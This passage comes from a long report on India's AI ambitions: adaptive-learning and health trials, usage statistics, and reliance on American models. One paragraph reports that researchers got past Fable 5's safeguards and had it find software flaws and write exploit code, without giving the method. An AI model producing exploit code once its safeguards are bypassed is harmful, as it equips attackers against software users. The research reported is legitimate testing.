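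If success depends on data, foreign companies can obtain much of it. Bhashini and AI4Bharat publish their collections for anyone to use, so they help Google as well as Indian start-ups. Sarvam's private recordings are harder to copy. Smaller languages may also give Indian companies some protection, because they bring in too little money to interest a global company, but that makes them unattractive to Indian companies too.

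Sarvam's Saaras v3 also has an Indian competitor, Indic-Transcribe-core, which had a lower error rate in all 15 languages that Josh Talks tested. Most organisations can run Indic-Transcribe-core free of charge in their own products. This is an example within India of the commoditisation that Nilekani predicts, and it helps a state government that wants a Telugu helpline more than a company that sells speech recognition.

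Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat also built on existing work, adapting an open model from Nvidia with Indian speech to make the recogniser. Sushant Sachdeva, a researcher at OpenAI, has recommended roughly this approach. According to Storyboard18, he said that Indian developers can build language models on publicly available ones without trying to rival companies such as his own. OpenAI would benefit from having fewer rivals, but the results in Telugu and Maithili support his advice.

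Nilekani's plan for applications does not require Indian speech companies to stay ahead of foreign ones. A farmer calling in Telugu needs a speech recogniser that works, and it matters little to her whether Google or Sarvam made it. The maker does matter for the claim that India's languages give it an edge over other countries. In Hindi, the language with the most speakers, Indian companies' lead in accuracy is already down to about one word in a hundred.

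## AI in schools and clinics

Nilekani's other two priorities are education and health, where researchers have completed the kind of trial that farm chatbots still lack. Most of these trials tested software older and simpler than a chatbot. They are still the best Indian evidence on whether an AI application leaves people better off, because they measured what pupils learned and what mothers did, as well as how accurate a program's predictions were.

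### How adaptive software picks the next exercise

Muralidharan and Singh (2025) report in *Adapting for scale* that the average class 8 pupil in a Rajasthan government school, aged about 13, does maths at a class 4 level. Pupils in class 8 range from a class 2 to a class 8 level, so a lesson from the class 8 textbook is too hard for most of them. Adaptive learning software gives each pupil questions suited to their level.

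Andhra Pradesh introduced such software in 2019 for maths in classes 6 to 9, in 520 government schools with 30 tablets each, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trial plans. The program, from the Indian company ConveGenius, starts each chapter with a short test to find out what the pupil missed in earlier years.

PAL Works's *Personalised Adaptive Learning (PAL)* (2026), a brochure from a group that promotes these products, gives the example of adding two-digit numbers with carrying. A pupil who writes 312 as the answer to 27 + 15 has added each column correctly but doesn't know what to do with the extra ten. The software takes her back to grouping ones into tens, with an explanation and easier questions. As she gets these right, it brings back carrying and makes the sums harder. She moves on to the next topic once she has shown she can do this one.

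The software's designers have to decide how many classes back it should go. Researchers in Andhra Pradesh randomly gave pupils in the same schools one of two versions, without telling them or their teachers which. One version could go back three or four classes and the other only one. In early results, pupils using the version that went further back scored about one percentage point higher on the software's own tests.

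The program selects from existing videos and questions and does not need a foundation model. It can place a pupil at the wrong level, but it cannot generate a false rule of arithmetic, as a language model might.

### Fourteen thousand pupils in Andhra Pradesh

A University of Chicago team led by the economist Michael Kremer tested the software between 2023 and 2025. The trial covered 14,000 pupils in 120 schools, according to EducationWorld. Half the schools had the software. Their pupils used it in place of two 40-minute maths lessons a week, so the trial compared it with ordinary teaching.

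Over 17 months, maths scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations in the comparison schools and by 0.74 in the schools with the software. The difference, 0.43, is large for an education programme. A standard deviation measures how spread out pupils' scores are, and a gain of 0.43 would move a pupil from the middle of the group to ahead of about two-thirds of it.

Vision IAS's *Personalised Adaptive Learning in A.P. led to better math learning outcomes* (2025) expresses the gain as 1.9 extra years of schooling. This conversion makes any programme look more effective in places where pupils learn little in a normal year. Girls gained 2.31 years and boys 1.54, partly because girls used the software more.

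The average pupil used the personalised learning software for 35.3 hours, according to Unacademy's *Personalised software doubled learning rates in Andhra govt schools*. At the planned 80 minutes a week, that is only about 26 weeks of use. Vision IAS reports that younger pupils averaged 42.3 hours and older ones 30.6, and that the programme cost $20–25 per pupil per year.

Part of the gain could come from familiarity with tablets, because pupils took the final test on them and those in the software schools used them every week. The researchers have since tested pupils on paper too but have not published the comparison. The registry entry also describes the choice of schools both as random assignment to the two groups and as a draw of the 60 software schools from those already in the government's programme, with odds that depended on past use. If the team favoured schools that already used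 the software a lot, the result would be too optimistic for the rest of the state.

The programme has grown well beyond the trial. By January 2026 it had reached 1,224 schools and 325,000 pupils, according to PAL Works.

### Better maths, same exam marks

An older trial by Muralidharan and Singh, run in Rajasthan from 2017 to 2020, had a more mixed result. It compared 40 government schools that used Mindspark, a program from the Indian company Educational Initiatives, with 40 that did not. After 18 months, pupils with Mindspark were ahead by 0.22 standard deviations in maths and 0.20 in Hindi.

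Their marks in the official class 5 and class 8 exams did not improve. Of the roughly 3.7 million maths questions that Mindspark gave class 8 pupils in the second year, more than 97% came from lower classes. A 13-year-old who finally understands fractions has learned something valuable, but the class 8 exam tests class 8 material. Nearly all teachers called the software useful, though mainly for understanding and not for exams. Muralidharan and Singh fairly point out that marks did not fall either, although pupils had lost a good part of their normal lessons. But parents and ministers mostly see exam marks, and a state that promises better marks from this kind of software may disappoint them.

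The Rajasthan results also show that a successful pilot's gains can shrink when the programme moves into ordinary schools. In an earlier Delhi trial with 619 pupils, Mindspark raised maths scores by 0.37 standard deviations in four and a half months. Those pupils had volunteered and attended after-school centres, which cost $180 per pupil per year. In Rajasthan the gain over a similar period was 0.15, at less than a quarter of the cost. The Rajasthan version was better value, but its gain was less than half what planners would have expected from the Delhi trial.

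It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from matching exercises to each pupil's level. De Barros and Ganimian (2023) studied 1,528 pupils in 15 Rajasthan schools, all of whom used adaptive software. Some pupils could open only the exercises for their own class, while others got exercises at their actual level. After nine months, the two groups did equally well on average. Only the weakest pupils benefited from getting exercises at their actual level, by 0.22 standard deviations.

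In the larger trials, the benefit for many pupils may have come from regular supervised practice, which a much simpler program could also provide.

### Someone to run the computer room

In 2023–24, 105 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh had free access to the American website Khan Academy, along with training for teachers and awards for the most engaged schools. Only 44% of the 27,309 registered pupils opened it even once that year, according to *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026). Teachers had too many other programmes to run, and nobody had shown them that this one worked. Power and internet connections also failed from time to time.

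The researchers then hired part-time staff for a random group of schools. These staff taught no maths, but they held two sessions a week, kept the tablets working, stopped pupils from playing games and chose which units to practise. Average use rose to 47.4 minutes a week, compared with 7.2 minutes in schools that had the same website but no extra staff. After 31 weeks, maths scores were higher by 0.33 to 0.47 standard deviations, depending on which schools the researchers counted.

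The lower figure is probably the better guide for a state government. Five of the 28 schools with extra staff dropped out because they lacked devices, internet access or support. The higher figures leave out four of these schools because the researchers suspected cheating on the first test. More than 40% of enrolled pupils missed the final test, and one of the three researchers works for Khan Academy. Pupils took the final test on paper, though, so familiarity with tablets cannot explain the gain. This makes the Andhra result more believable too.

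| Trial | Schools | Length | Gain in maths (standard deviations) | Yearly cost per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andhra Pradesh, 2023–25 | 120 | 17 months | 0.43 | $20–25 |
| Rajasthan, 2017–19 | 80 | 18 months | 0.22 | $37–41 |
| Uttar Pradesh, 2024–25 | 80 | 31 weeks | 0.33 | about $24 |

Each trial used its own test, so small differences between the gains mean little. The Uttar Pradesh cost excludes tablets, which the schools already had.

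Very little of this money pays for software. In Uttar Pradesh, 61% went on the extra staff and their training. In Rajasthan, Educational Initiatives waived its licence fee for the trial and promised to charge no more than $2 per pupil per year in later large government programmes. That $2 makes up about 5% of the yearly cost of $37–41, and most of the rest paid for laptops and people. Nilekani may well be right that AI will become a commodity, but that would hardly change the budget of a programme like this.

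Cutting the staff is riskier. In the third year of the Rajasthan trial, officials made each computer-room assistant cover three or four schools instead of one. Use of Mindspark fell by about half. It took four months to recover, after the company noticed the drop in its records and pressed the schools about it. Teachers were supposed to attend every session, but observers found them in the room only about half the time.

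This evidence supports Nilekani's emphasis on institutions. Kremer likewise said at the launch of a World Bank report in October 2026 that AI needs "humans and institutional elements" along with software, IANS reported. The evidence is less encouraging about speed, because a state has to hire and supervise staff district by district, even if an app can reach a million phones in a month.

Andhra Pradesh runs its programme with fewer people, and each field worker looks after 10 to 15 schools. Kremer's team is testing across 524 schools whether more frequent visits increase use. Central Square Foundation (2026), a non-profit that worked on the programme, has published a guide for other states that stresses trained and willing teachers, enough devices and constant monitoring.

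### AI tutors

Unlike adaptive software, a tutor built on a language model could answer a pupil in her own language when she asks why the extra ten moves to the next column, and give a different explanation if she didn't understand the first. It could also present a wrong method as if it were correct.

Andhra Pradesh planned to start an AI tutor project for classes 9 and 10 in September 2026, according to *Private -to-government School Shift by Students Crosses 1 Lakh in AP* (Ilyas, 2026). The education minister, Nara Lokesh, suggested linking the tutor to the handheld clickers that pupils use to answer questions in class. No results are available yet.

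The choice of classes is bold because class 10 ends in a public exam that affects a pupil's future. Muralidharan and Singh kept classes 9 and 10 out of their trial for that reason. If the tutor goes back to class 5 material, it may repeat the Rajasthan result of more learning but no better marks, but if it stays with the class 10 syllabus, it may mostly help pupils who were already keeping up. The state's earlier trial gives little evidence of which is more likely, because it stopped at class 9 and tested a different kind of program.

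Oreopoulos and colleagues think AI tutors could add to what existing platforms offer, provided schools also supply supervision. Fewer than half of the pupils in Uttar Pradesh opened a free website even once, so it seems sensible to arrange supervision first.

### Which mothers to call

Health programmes have a similar shortage of staff, and one of the best-studied Indian uses of AI is meant to help them make the most of the workers they have. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, runs a free service called mMitra that sends recorded voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. Many women stop listening. A call from a health worker can bring some of them back, but workers can't call them all (*Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, 2021). An AI system called SAHELI chooses which women they should call each week.

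SAHELI treats the choice of which women to call as a "restless bandit" problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler with many machines and few coins has to decide which ones to play. In SAHELI, each woman corresponds to a machine, and each call that workers have time to make corresponds to a coin. The problem is "restless" because a woman's behaviour can change whether or not anyone calls her.

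Each week the system classes every woman as listening or not listening. Using records of similar women, it estimates how likely she is to listen the following week with a call and without one. Take three invented cases:

- Asha is listening. She has a 90% chance of continuing, or 92% with a call.
- Bina has stopped. A call would raise her chance of returning from 10% to 40%.
- Chitra has also stopped. A call would raise her chance from 5% to 10%.

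A system that ranked women only by how likely they were to drop out would choose Chitra. SAHELI would choose Bina, because a call makes the most difference to her. The full calculation also accounts for later weeks and gives each woman a number called a Whittle index. Suppose the programme earned an imaginary reward for every week it did not call a woman. Her index is the reward at which calling her and not calling her would be equally good. Health workers then call the women with the highest indices until they run out of time.

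The project's engineers also learned that a health programme does not always need better predictions. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026), a review of the project's first five years, lists "decision-focused learning" among its main lessons. Engineers normally train a model to predict as accurately as possible for everyone, then use the predictions to decide whom to call. With decision-focused learning, they train the model to produce a good list of calls, so it can be quite wrong about women whom nobody would have called anyway.

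### From listening to healthier habits

*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports an early test that followed 23,003 women for seven weeks. When the system chose which women to call, about 30% fewer stopped engaging with the messages than in the comparison groups. ARMMAN later adopted the system for regular use.

But a woman can listen to every message without changing her behavior. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) acknowledges that the researchers had always judged SAHELI by how much women listened, and that nobody had linked its calls to what women did.

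*Beyond Listenership* (2025) provides some of that evidence. Women in the group for which AI chose the calls were more likely to take iron or calcium supplements after giving birth, and they knew more about important health topics. *Decisions and Deployment* also reports statistically significant improvements in mothers' health habits.

This is much more than most AI health projects can offer, though the people who built the system also did the research, and none of these studies appears to have measured deaths or serious complications. There is some reason to expect physical benefits, because an earlier randomised trial of mMitra's voice calls, by Hegde and Doshi, found an effect on babies' birth weight. But that trial tested the calls, not SAHELI's method of choosing whom to phone. Advice to take iron tablets also helps a woman only if her clinic has them in stock.

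### Chest X-rays and tuberculosis

AI also helps find people with tuberculosis (TB) by reading chest X-rays. Many people with TB have no obvious symptoms. In India's national survey of 2019–2021, nearly 43% of cases would have been missed without a chest X-ray, according to Science Chronicle's *Chest X-ray interpretation using AI can detect more TB cases* (2025). Many places have no radiologist to read the X-rays.

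Software called qXR, from the Mumbai company Qure.ai, reads a digital chest X-ray in less than a minute and estimates how likely it is to show TB. The World Health Organization has recommended this kind of software since 2021 for people over 15. The software does not make the diagnosis. If its score is above a limit the programme has set, a health worker sends the patient for a laboratory test, usually of mucus coughed up from the lungs. Patients who test positive normally take drugs for about six months.

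The WHO's target for TB screening tools is to flag at least 90% of people who have the disease and clear at least 70% of those who don't. If a programme X-rayed 1,000 people, 20 of whom had TB, software that just met the target would flag 18 of the 20 and 294 of the 980 people without TB. The laboratory would then have to test 312 people to find 18 patients. If the laboratory is slow, even a good X-ray programme could easily lead to a long queue and few extra patients on treatment.

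The non-profit PATH tried qXR in eight private X-ray laboratories in Nagpur. *Implementing a chest X-ray artificial intelligence tool to enhance tuberculosis screening*, by Vijayan, Jondhale and colleagues, describes how the programme screened 10,481 people who might have had TB. Radiologists also read the X-rays, and either a radiologist or the software flagged 2,303 people. The software caught some patients whom the radiologists had cleared, which raised the number of confirmed cases by about 16%.

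That is a gain in detection in actual use, rather than a high score on a set of old images, but the project was small and limited to one city. Although laboratories had to meet technical requirements before joining, the team still had trouble with installation, internet connections and a shortage of people to interpret the findings. The study had no comparison group of clinics without the software, so it cannot show whether the software led more patients in Nagpur to start treatment or recover.

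Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, made a larger claim in October 2026, saying that TB detection had risen by 35%. In the same speech, he credited a voice assistant with higher sugarcane yields. He did not say where or over what period TB detection had risen, or how much of the rise came from AI, and testing more people would also raise detection.

Finding more patients helps only if clinics can treat them. In March 2024 the health ministry told India's states to buy TB drugs locally because central supplies were late. If the software finds a patient early but the patient then waits weeks for medicine, he loses much of the advantage and can infect other people during the wait.

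Charlotte Watts of Wellcome, a British health charity, said there was "limited evidence" about what poorer countries can feasibly build into their health systems, according to ImpactAlpha's *India is a testing ground for ‘good AI’ infrastructure and inclusive applications*. Wellcome and two other foundations are putting $60 million into evaluating AI tools that help health workers diagnose and refer patients in Africa and in South and Southeast Asia. For TB in India, the most useful number would be how many more people finish treatment in districts that use the software than in similar districts that do not, but neither Qure.ai nor the minister has provided it.

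## How much India uses AI

Few Indian applications have had a trial like the one in Andhra Pradesh schools, so people usually judge whether India leads in AI by counting users. Nilekani did this in 2023, when he forecast that India would have the most daily users by the end of the decade. That forecast is close to coming true, at least for one product. India now has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, according to Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's Indian business. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) reported the claim in November.

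A country could also lead by having the largest share of its people using AI, using it most intensively, using it in the most companies, or selling the most AI products abroad. "Use-case capital" could mean any of these, and India's position varies widely across them.

### Users in total and as a share of the population

OpenAI counts anyone who has sent at least one message in the past seven days as a weekly user, so someone who asked one question counts the same as someone who used ChatGPT for programming all week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that India had 100 million weekly users, second to the United States, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* (2026). Singh said in November that the number had doubled since January, but gave neither the January figure nor a new total.

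If January's figure was just under 100 million, India now has nearly 200 million weekly ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the worldwide total at more than 1 billion, so roughly a fifth of users would be in India. India also has a little over a fifth of the people in the countries where ChatGPT is available. Indians would therefore be about as likely to use it as anyone else, and India's first place would mostly reflect the size of its population.

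Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.6% of Indians aged 15–64 used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, against 17.8% worldwide. That puts India 63rd of 147 economies. In the first half of 2025, India's share was 14.2%, which was 0.9 percentage points below the world average. The gap has since narrowed to 0.2 points.

An average rank is respectable for a country as poor as India. Romania and Turkey, which have much higher incomes per person, are almost level with it. But the American share rose by five points over the same period, to 31.3%, while India's rose by 3.4 points. India is therefore gaining on the world average but falling further behind the United States.

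Microsoft estimates AI use from anonymised records of activity on devices that run its software. It then adjusts for how many people have a device and how much they use phones, according to *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Most Indians go online by phone, so the Indian estimate depends heavily on that adjustment.

### India beside the United States and Singapore

Anthropic measures how much people use its assistant, Claude, by sampling conversations and sorting them by country. Its Economic Index then adjusts each country's share of Claude use for population:

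usage index = share of Claude use ÷ share of working-age population

Anthropic's report of September 2025 scored countries on their use of Claude relative to population. A score of 1 means that a country uses Claude as much as its population would predict. India scored 0.27 and Singapore 4.6. *Where people use Claude AI the most* (Wanyoike, 2026) puts India's share of all Claude use at 7.2%, second to the United States at 21.6%.

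Dividing India's 7.2% share by its index of 0.27 gives its share of the working-age population in the comparison, about 27%. India's share of the whole world's working-age population is nearer 19%, but the comparison leaves out China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The United States has a little over a fifth as many working-age people as India, or about 6% of the total, so its 21.6% share gives an index of about 3.6. The table compares these figures with Microsoft's, using approximate populations.

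| | India | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| People aged 15–64 | 990 million | 220 million | 4.3 million |
| Share using AI, early 2026 (Microsoft) | 17.6% | 31.3% | 63.4% |
| Users this implies | 174 million | 69 million | 2.7 million |
| Share of all Claude use, 2025 | 7.2% | 21.6% | about 0.5% |
| Claude usage index, 2025 | 0.27 | about 3.6 | 4.6 |

Singapore has too few people to rank high in total users, but its residents are more than three times as likely as Indians to use AI. That comparison comes from Microsoft, which counts anyone who used AI at all. Anthropic's figures show a much larger difference for Claude, with about 17 times as much use per person in Singapore as in India and 13 times as much in the United States. These figures measure the volume of use of one product that is especially popular with programmers, so they leave out Indians who use only ChatGPT.

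The third row is not a reliable headcount. Microsoft's share implies 69 million American users in early 2026, but Altman's ranking implies that ChatGPT alone had more than 100 million weekly users there. Users over 64 and people with two accounts could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Microsoft's figures are better for comparing countries than for counting users.

India's low Claude score is roughly what its income would predict. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher income per person tends to have a 0.7% higher score. American income per person is about 30 times India's, so the American score should be about 11 times India's (30^0.7), and it was actually 13 times. India's score has hardly changed since. Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage, but leads in coding* (2026) gives it as 0.28 in the March report, 98th of 116 countries. If Nilekani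 is right that India is unusually good at spreading technology, it should be using more AI than its income predicts. Microsoft's data suggest that it does, but Anthropic's suggest that its use is roughly in line with its income.

### What Indians use AI for

In November 2025, 45.2% of the tasks Indians gave Claude concerned software, according to CIOL. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks No. 2 in AI Usage* calls this the highest proportion in the world. Usage was concentrated in Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi. CIOL also reports that Indians using Claude took about 15 minutes to finish tasks that would normally take 3.8 hours. The 3.8 hours is an estimate of the time needed without Claude, so the comparison is weak evidence of a fifteenfold gain in productivity.

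OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026), with data up to November 2025, reports that about 35% of Indian messages concerned work, compared with 30% worldwide. Indian users asked about coding at nearly three times the rate of the median country, and about education and learning at nearly twice the rate. People aged 18–24 sent almost half of Indian messages, against about a third worldwide. Just under 60% of Indian users had typically masculine names, whereas the worldwide split was about even.

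OpenAI also ranks India among the top five countries for "per-person" use of the features that make a model reason at length, according to Business Standard's *India among most advanced AI markets, leads in coding, data use*. "Per person" appears to mean per user, so India could rank this high even if use across its population is low. The same report found adoption limited to a few large cities.

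Two details in OpenAI's data are relevant to Nilekani's argument about language. Indian use was above the global median for every tool OpenAI measured except Voice Mode, the feature for talking aloud to ChatGPT. By June 2026 the leading languages on ChatGPT after English were Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). At least 100 million Indians use ChatGPT, so Hindi would probably have been among the leading languages if most of them wrote in it. Some use other Indian languages, but many must be writing mainly in English.

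Nilekani's voice services are meant for different people from these users. Singh seems to agree that the next users will be different. He said OpenAI's real focus was Hindi and regional languages, voice, and products for cheap Android phones, according to *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (杨, 2026). Local companies will therefore compete with a well-funded OpenAI for those users.

### Paying users, companies and exports

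OpenAI has not disclosed how many Indians pay for ChatGPT, and Singh called turning users into subscribers a challenge. In August 2025 the company launched ChatGPT Go, a subscription that cost less than $5 a month. From 4 November it gave new Indian subscribers a free year, so the doubling that Singh described took place during this offer, and the first free years were only ending as he spoke. In August, Gupta (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* that OpenAI had also turned to advertising. The number of people who have stayed on and paid a year from now would be a much better sign of how much Indians value the service.

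There is less evidence on how much companies use AI. India is among the top five countries for users of OpenAI's API, which developers use to build its models into their own products. Singh said Indian businesses were moving from pilots to regular use, but he did not say how many customers there were. Surveys of large companies would not be enough either, because they would miss the informal sector, where roughly 500 million Indians work, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

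Some of that informal use is probably hidden in the consumer data. A tailor who asks ChatGPT to write an advertisement does so from a personal account, so OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) would record a work message from an individual. The dataset leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Coding help had fallen to 4.6% of ChatGPT requests worldwide by the autumn of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*), and OpenAI thinks coding tools are taking over technical work. Leaving out Codex therefore probably understates India's use more than most countries'.

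Exports are the hardest to measure. The standard international categories for trade in services don't separate out AI, so a diagnostic program sold to a Kenyan hospital is counted under computer services. A free product may not appear in the trade figures at all. The Ethiopian farm service that reused Maharashtra's approach is a good example of India leading in applications, but it may have earned India almost nothing because the software is open source.

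### Foreign products and Indian ones

None of these datasets separates India's use of foreign AI applications from its use of Indian-built ones, but consumers clearly use foreign ones far more. If each of ChatGPT's 100 million Indian users in February had sent just one message a week, that would have been about 14 million messages a day. Kisan e-Mitra, the government's older farm chatbot, was answering about 8,000 a day. Bhashini's 15 million daily requests are model runs, not messages from people. Some critics see ChatGPT's popularity as a sign that India is becoming a "digital colony".

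The usual measures also miss much of the AI use Nilekani recommends. Microsoft's figure covers only selected AI websites and apps, not AI built into other software, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). The figure probably excludes a farmer who calls Bharat-VISTAAR from a basic phone, or a mother who gets a call from a health worker because SAHELI selected her. India could therefore succeed at what he proposes and hardly move in the rankings. For now, the Indian services publish too little about their use to show that this is happening.

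Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, writes that India has built a lively collection of specialised AI systems, but that almost all of them depend on models from a handful of American laboratories.

### Aneja's case for independent evaluation

Two weeks after Nilekani's speech, Aneja (2026), in *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty*, agreed with him that India's opportunity lies in making AI useful rather than in building the most advanced model, but objected to how India was measuring its progress. She argues that Indian policymakers have come to treat impact as a count of users, sectors and languages. These counts don't measure whether a system works or what new harm it causes, and a system that does well under close supervision may be dangerous where supervision is weak.

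Aneja's remedy is independent evaluation, which she wants the government to secure through its buying power. The state is among the largest buyers of AI in India, and it also pays for computing, datasets and Indian models. She proposes that it buy only systems with demonstrated performance in Indian languages and evidence of safety in the setting where people will use them. For high-stakes uses, she also wants monitoring to continue after launch. She considers independent evaluation more urgent because the government's November 2025 AI guidelines rely largely on companies regulating themselves.

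Evaluation would also give India some control over models it doesn't own, because a buyer that can test models for itself can refuse one or switch to another. Aneja objects to dependence only when a country cannot negotiate the terms.

For a Telugu farm helpline, her rule might require the supplier to pass a test on recordings of real callers before winning the contract. Agronomists with no stake in the contract would grade a sample of answers whenever the supplier changed the model.

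Aneja admits that the methods are immature. She cites a review of 445 tests for language models, which found that only 16% used rigorous methods to compare models. Many Indian languages have no test data, and translated English questions do not reflect how people speak. Such tests also cannot replace trials. Purchasing rules cover only what the government buys, so they would not apply to ChatGPT, which Indians chose for themselves, and might not apply to a service that runs on free credits. Aneja notes that AI companies now give away such credits as a kind of development aid.

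There is also a good case for counting users, and Aneja calls the counts useful. An application can't help people who don't open it, as Khan Academy's first year in Uttar Pradesh's boarding schools showed. Usage records are also quick, as Educational Initiatives found in Rajasthan, whereas a randomised trial can take two years, and the model it tested may be obsolete by then. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, similarly argues in the foreword to the company's report on India that official statistics are too slow for decisions about training and small businesses, and that usage data can show which groups are being left out. OpenAI gains from attention to its user numbers, but Chatterji is right about the delay.

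Usage counts are most informative when people are free to stop. A student who returns to ChatGPT every week presumably gets something from it, though she may be wrong about how much she is learning. The operators of MahaVISTAAR and Bharat-VISTAAR could publish how many callers return within a month, by language and district. This would take far less work than a trial, and districts where few callers return would be a sensible place to start checking the services' answers.

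## Dependence on American models and India's effort to build its own

An Indian service that runs on an American model can lose access to it overnight for reasons unrelated to India. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of the world's most capable models, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department put export controls on both, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer. They came back on 1 July.

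### Who lost access

Indian reports often describe the order as a ban on people without American citizenship. Prokerala's *India must build foundational AI models to avoid foreign dependence* (2026), for example, describes the models as "restricted for non-US citizens". The order was worded differently and had a wider effect. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign staff. According to S&P Global (2026), the commerce secretary's letter required a licence before any foreign person could use the models. US export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens, so an Indian engineer in California with a green card could probably have kept using Fable 5 under the order, while a colleague on a work visa could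 not.

In practice both of them lost access, and so did every American. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut the models down worldwide because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models kept working, and for those 19 days an Indian start-up could use the same Claude models as its competitors in San Francisco.

Nationality mattered more when access returned. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to vetted partners who use it to defend software. The US government restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June. Everyone could use Fable 5 again from 1 July, but on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos for other partners, American and foreign. This may be why S&P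 Global calls the restriction "partially reversed" while Anthropic says the government lifted it. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 AI Models Globally*, some Indian agencies and companies had recently gained access to Mythos, so they probably waited longer than their American counterparts.

The cause of the order was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it find flaws in software. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including China's Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. No contract or diplomatic effort by India would have prevented the order, whatever its merits.

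### What it did to Indian companies

The directive reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on Friday in Washington, nearly 3 a.m. on Saturday in India. The models were three days old, so few companies can have built anything important on them. *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026), published that Saturday, reported no direct impact yet.

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* gave a more alarming account. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and one day before the order, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the country's largest IT company, announced a partnership that would give Claude to 50,000 employees. The Next Web described the deal as "now in limbo", which seems exaggerated because TCS could still use all of Anthropic's older models.

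Industry analysts expected limited disruption. HFS Research's *Anthropic pulling the plug will push Indian IT firms* (2026), first published by Moneycontrol, quotes one who predicted project delays and contract reviews for work that relied on the most advanced Claude models. Another called the restrictions "not a major operational issue today", and a third pointed out that most AI work does not need the newest model. None of them named a contract that an Indian company had lost or a service that had stopped.

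Cybersecurity is the most likely exception. In April, the companies behind the payment services Paytm, Razorpay and Pine Labs asked Anthropic for early access to an earlier version of Mythos so they could look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). A payments company may lose a lot if criminals gain access to a better model than its own engineers have, while a farm helpline loses little by using an older model.

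### "One or two generations" behind

Ten days after the order, the brokerage Bernstein argued in a report that India could not build a long-term AI industry on foreign models. It warned that Indian companies might have to work with systems "one or two generations" behind those in the United States and China, with which even good engineers would struggle to compete. Bernstein compared advanced models to fighter jets, which a few countries make and sell only to approved buyers. Governments had already restricted critical minerals, chip-making equipment and then AI chips, and Bernstein thought models would be next, according to Outlook Business.

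The estimate of one or two generations is plausible, but generations are now short. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and had reached Fable 5.2 by November. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three or four months on most measures, so a country that had to rely on them would be about as far behind as Bernstein feared. That could be a serious handicap for software companies selling to American clients.

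Bernstein's remedy also addresses only a small part of the problem it identifies. It recommends specialised models for fields such as healthcare, industry and defence, trained on data that only Indian organisations hold. Such models could be useful and hard to copy, but they would not replace a general model for writing software, where falling a generation behind does the most harm. Bernstein had earlier considered it unlikely that India would produce world-beating models without much larger and steadier funding, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI, Google & Perplexity’s Entry Puts India’s Tech Sovereignty at Risk*.

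In the same analysis, Bernstein warned application builders that as the underlying models improve, products built on them become easier to copy and have to compete on price. Nilekani expects models to become commodities while applications keep their value, but Bernstein thought applications could become commodities too.

### Raghavan's "digital colony"

Vivek Raghavan, the co-founder of Sarvam AI, objects to the export of Indian data as well as the risk of a cut-off. At the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November 2026, he said India should not be proud of being the largest user of ChatGPT. He said India exported cotton and imported cloth a century ago, and now "we are exporting data and importing intelligence", Business Standard reported. In his account, foreign companies train their models on Indians' questions, and Indians use the models more as they improve.

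The comparison is inexact because cotton that went to Lancashire was no longer in India, whereas a conversation can be copied, and an Indian company could collect similar ones if it had the users. The argument also fits consumer products better than business ones. OpenAI may train on consumer conversations unless the user opts out, but by default it doesn't train on what businesses send through its programming interface. A state government could therefore build a helpline on an American model without handing over its farmers' questions for training.

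Raghavan's argument about money and skills is stronger. Indian users' fees pay for research in California, and engineers who only use someone else's model don't learn to train one. Both problems would remain even if the US government never restricted another model.

Raghavan's company, Sarvam, sells models, so it would gain if Indian buyers took his advice. But on the day of his speech, Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that runs on chips in India and offers developers both Sarvam's models and global ones through a single interface. The global models are presumably open-weight. Sarvam is selling Indians a way to use foreign models without depending on a foreign company to run them. Its position is therefore more moderate than the talk of colonies suggests.

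### Switching suppliers and downloading models

Much of the advice after June was to avoid depending on one supplier. Phil Fersht, who runs HFS Research, expected the winning IT companies to be those that could work with any model.

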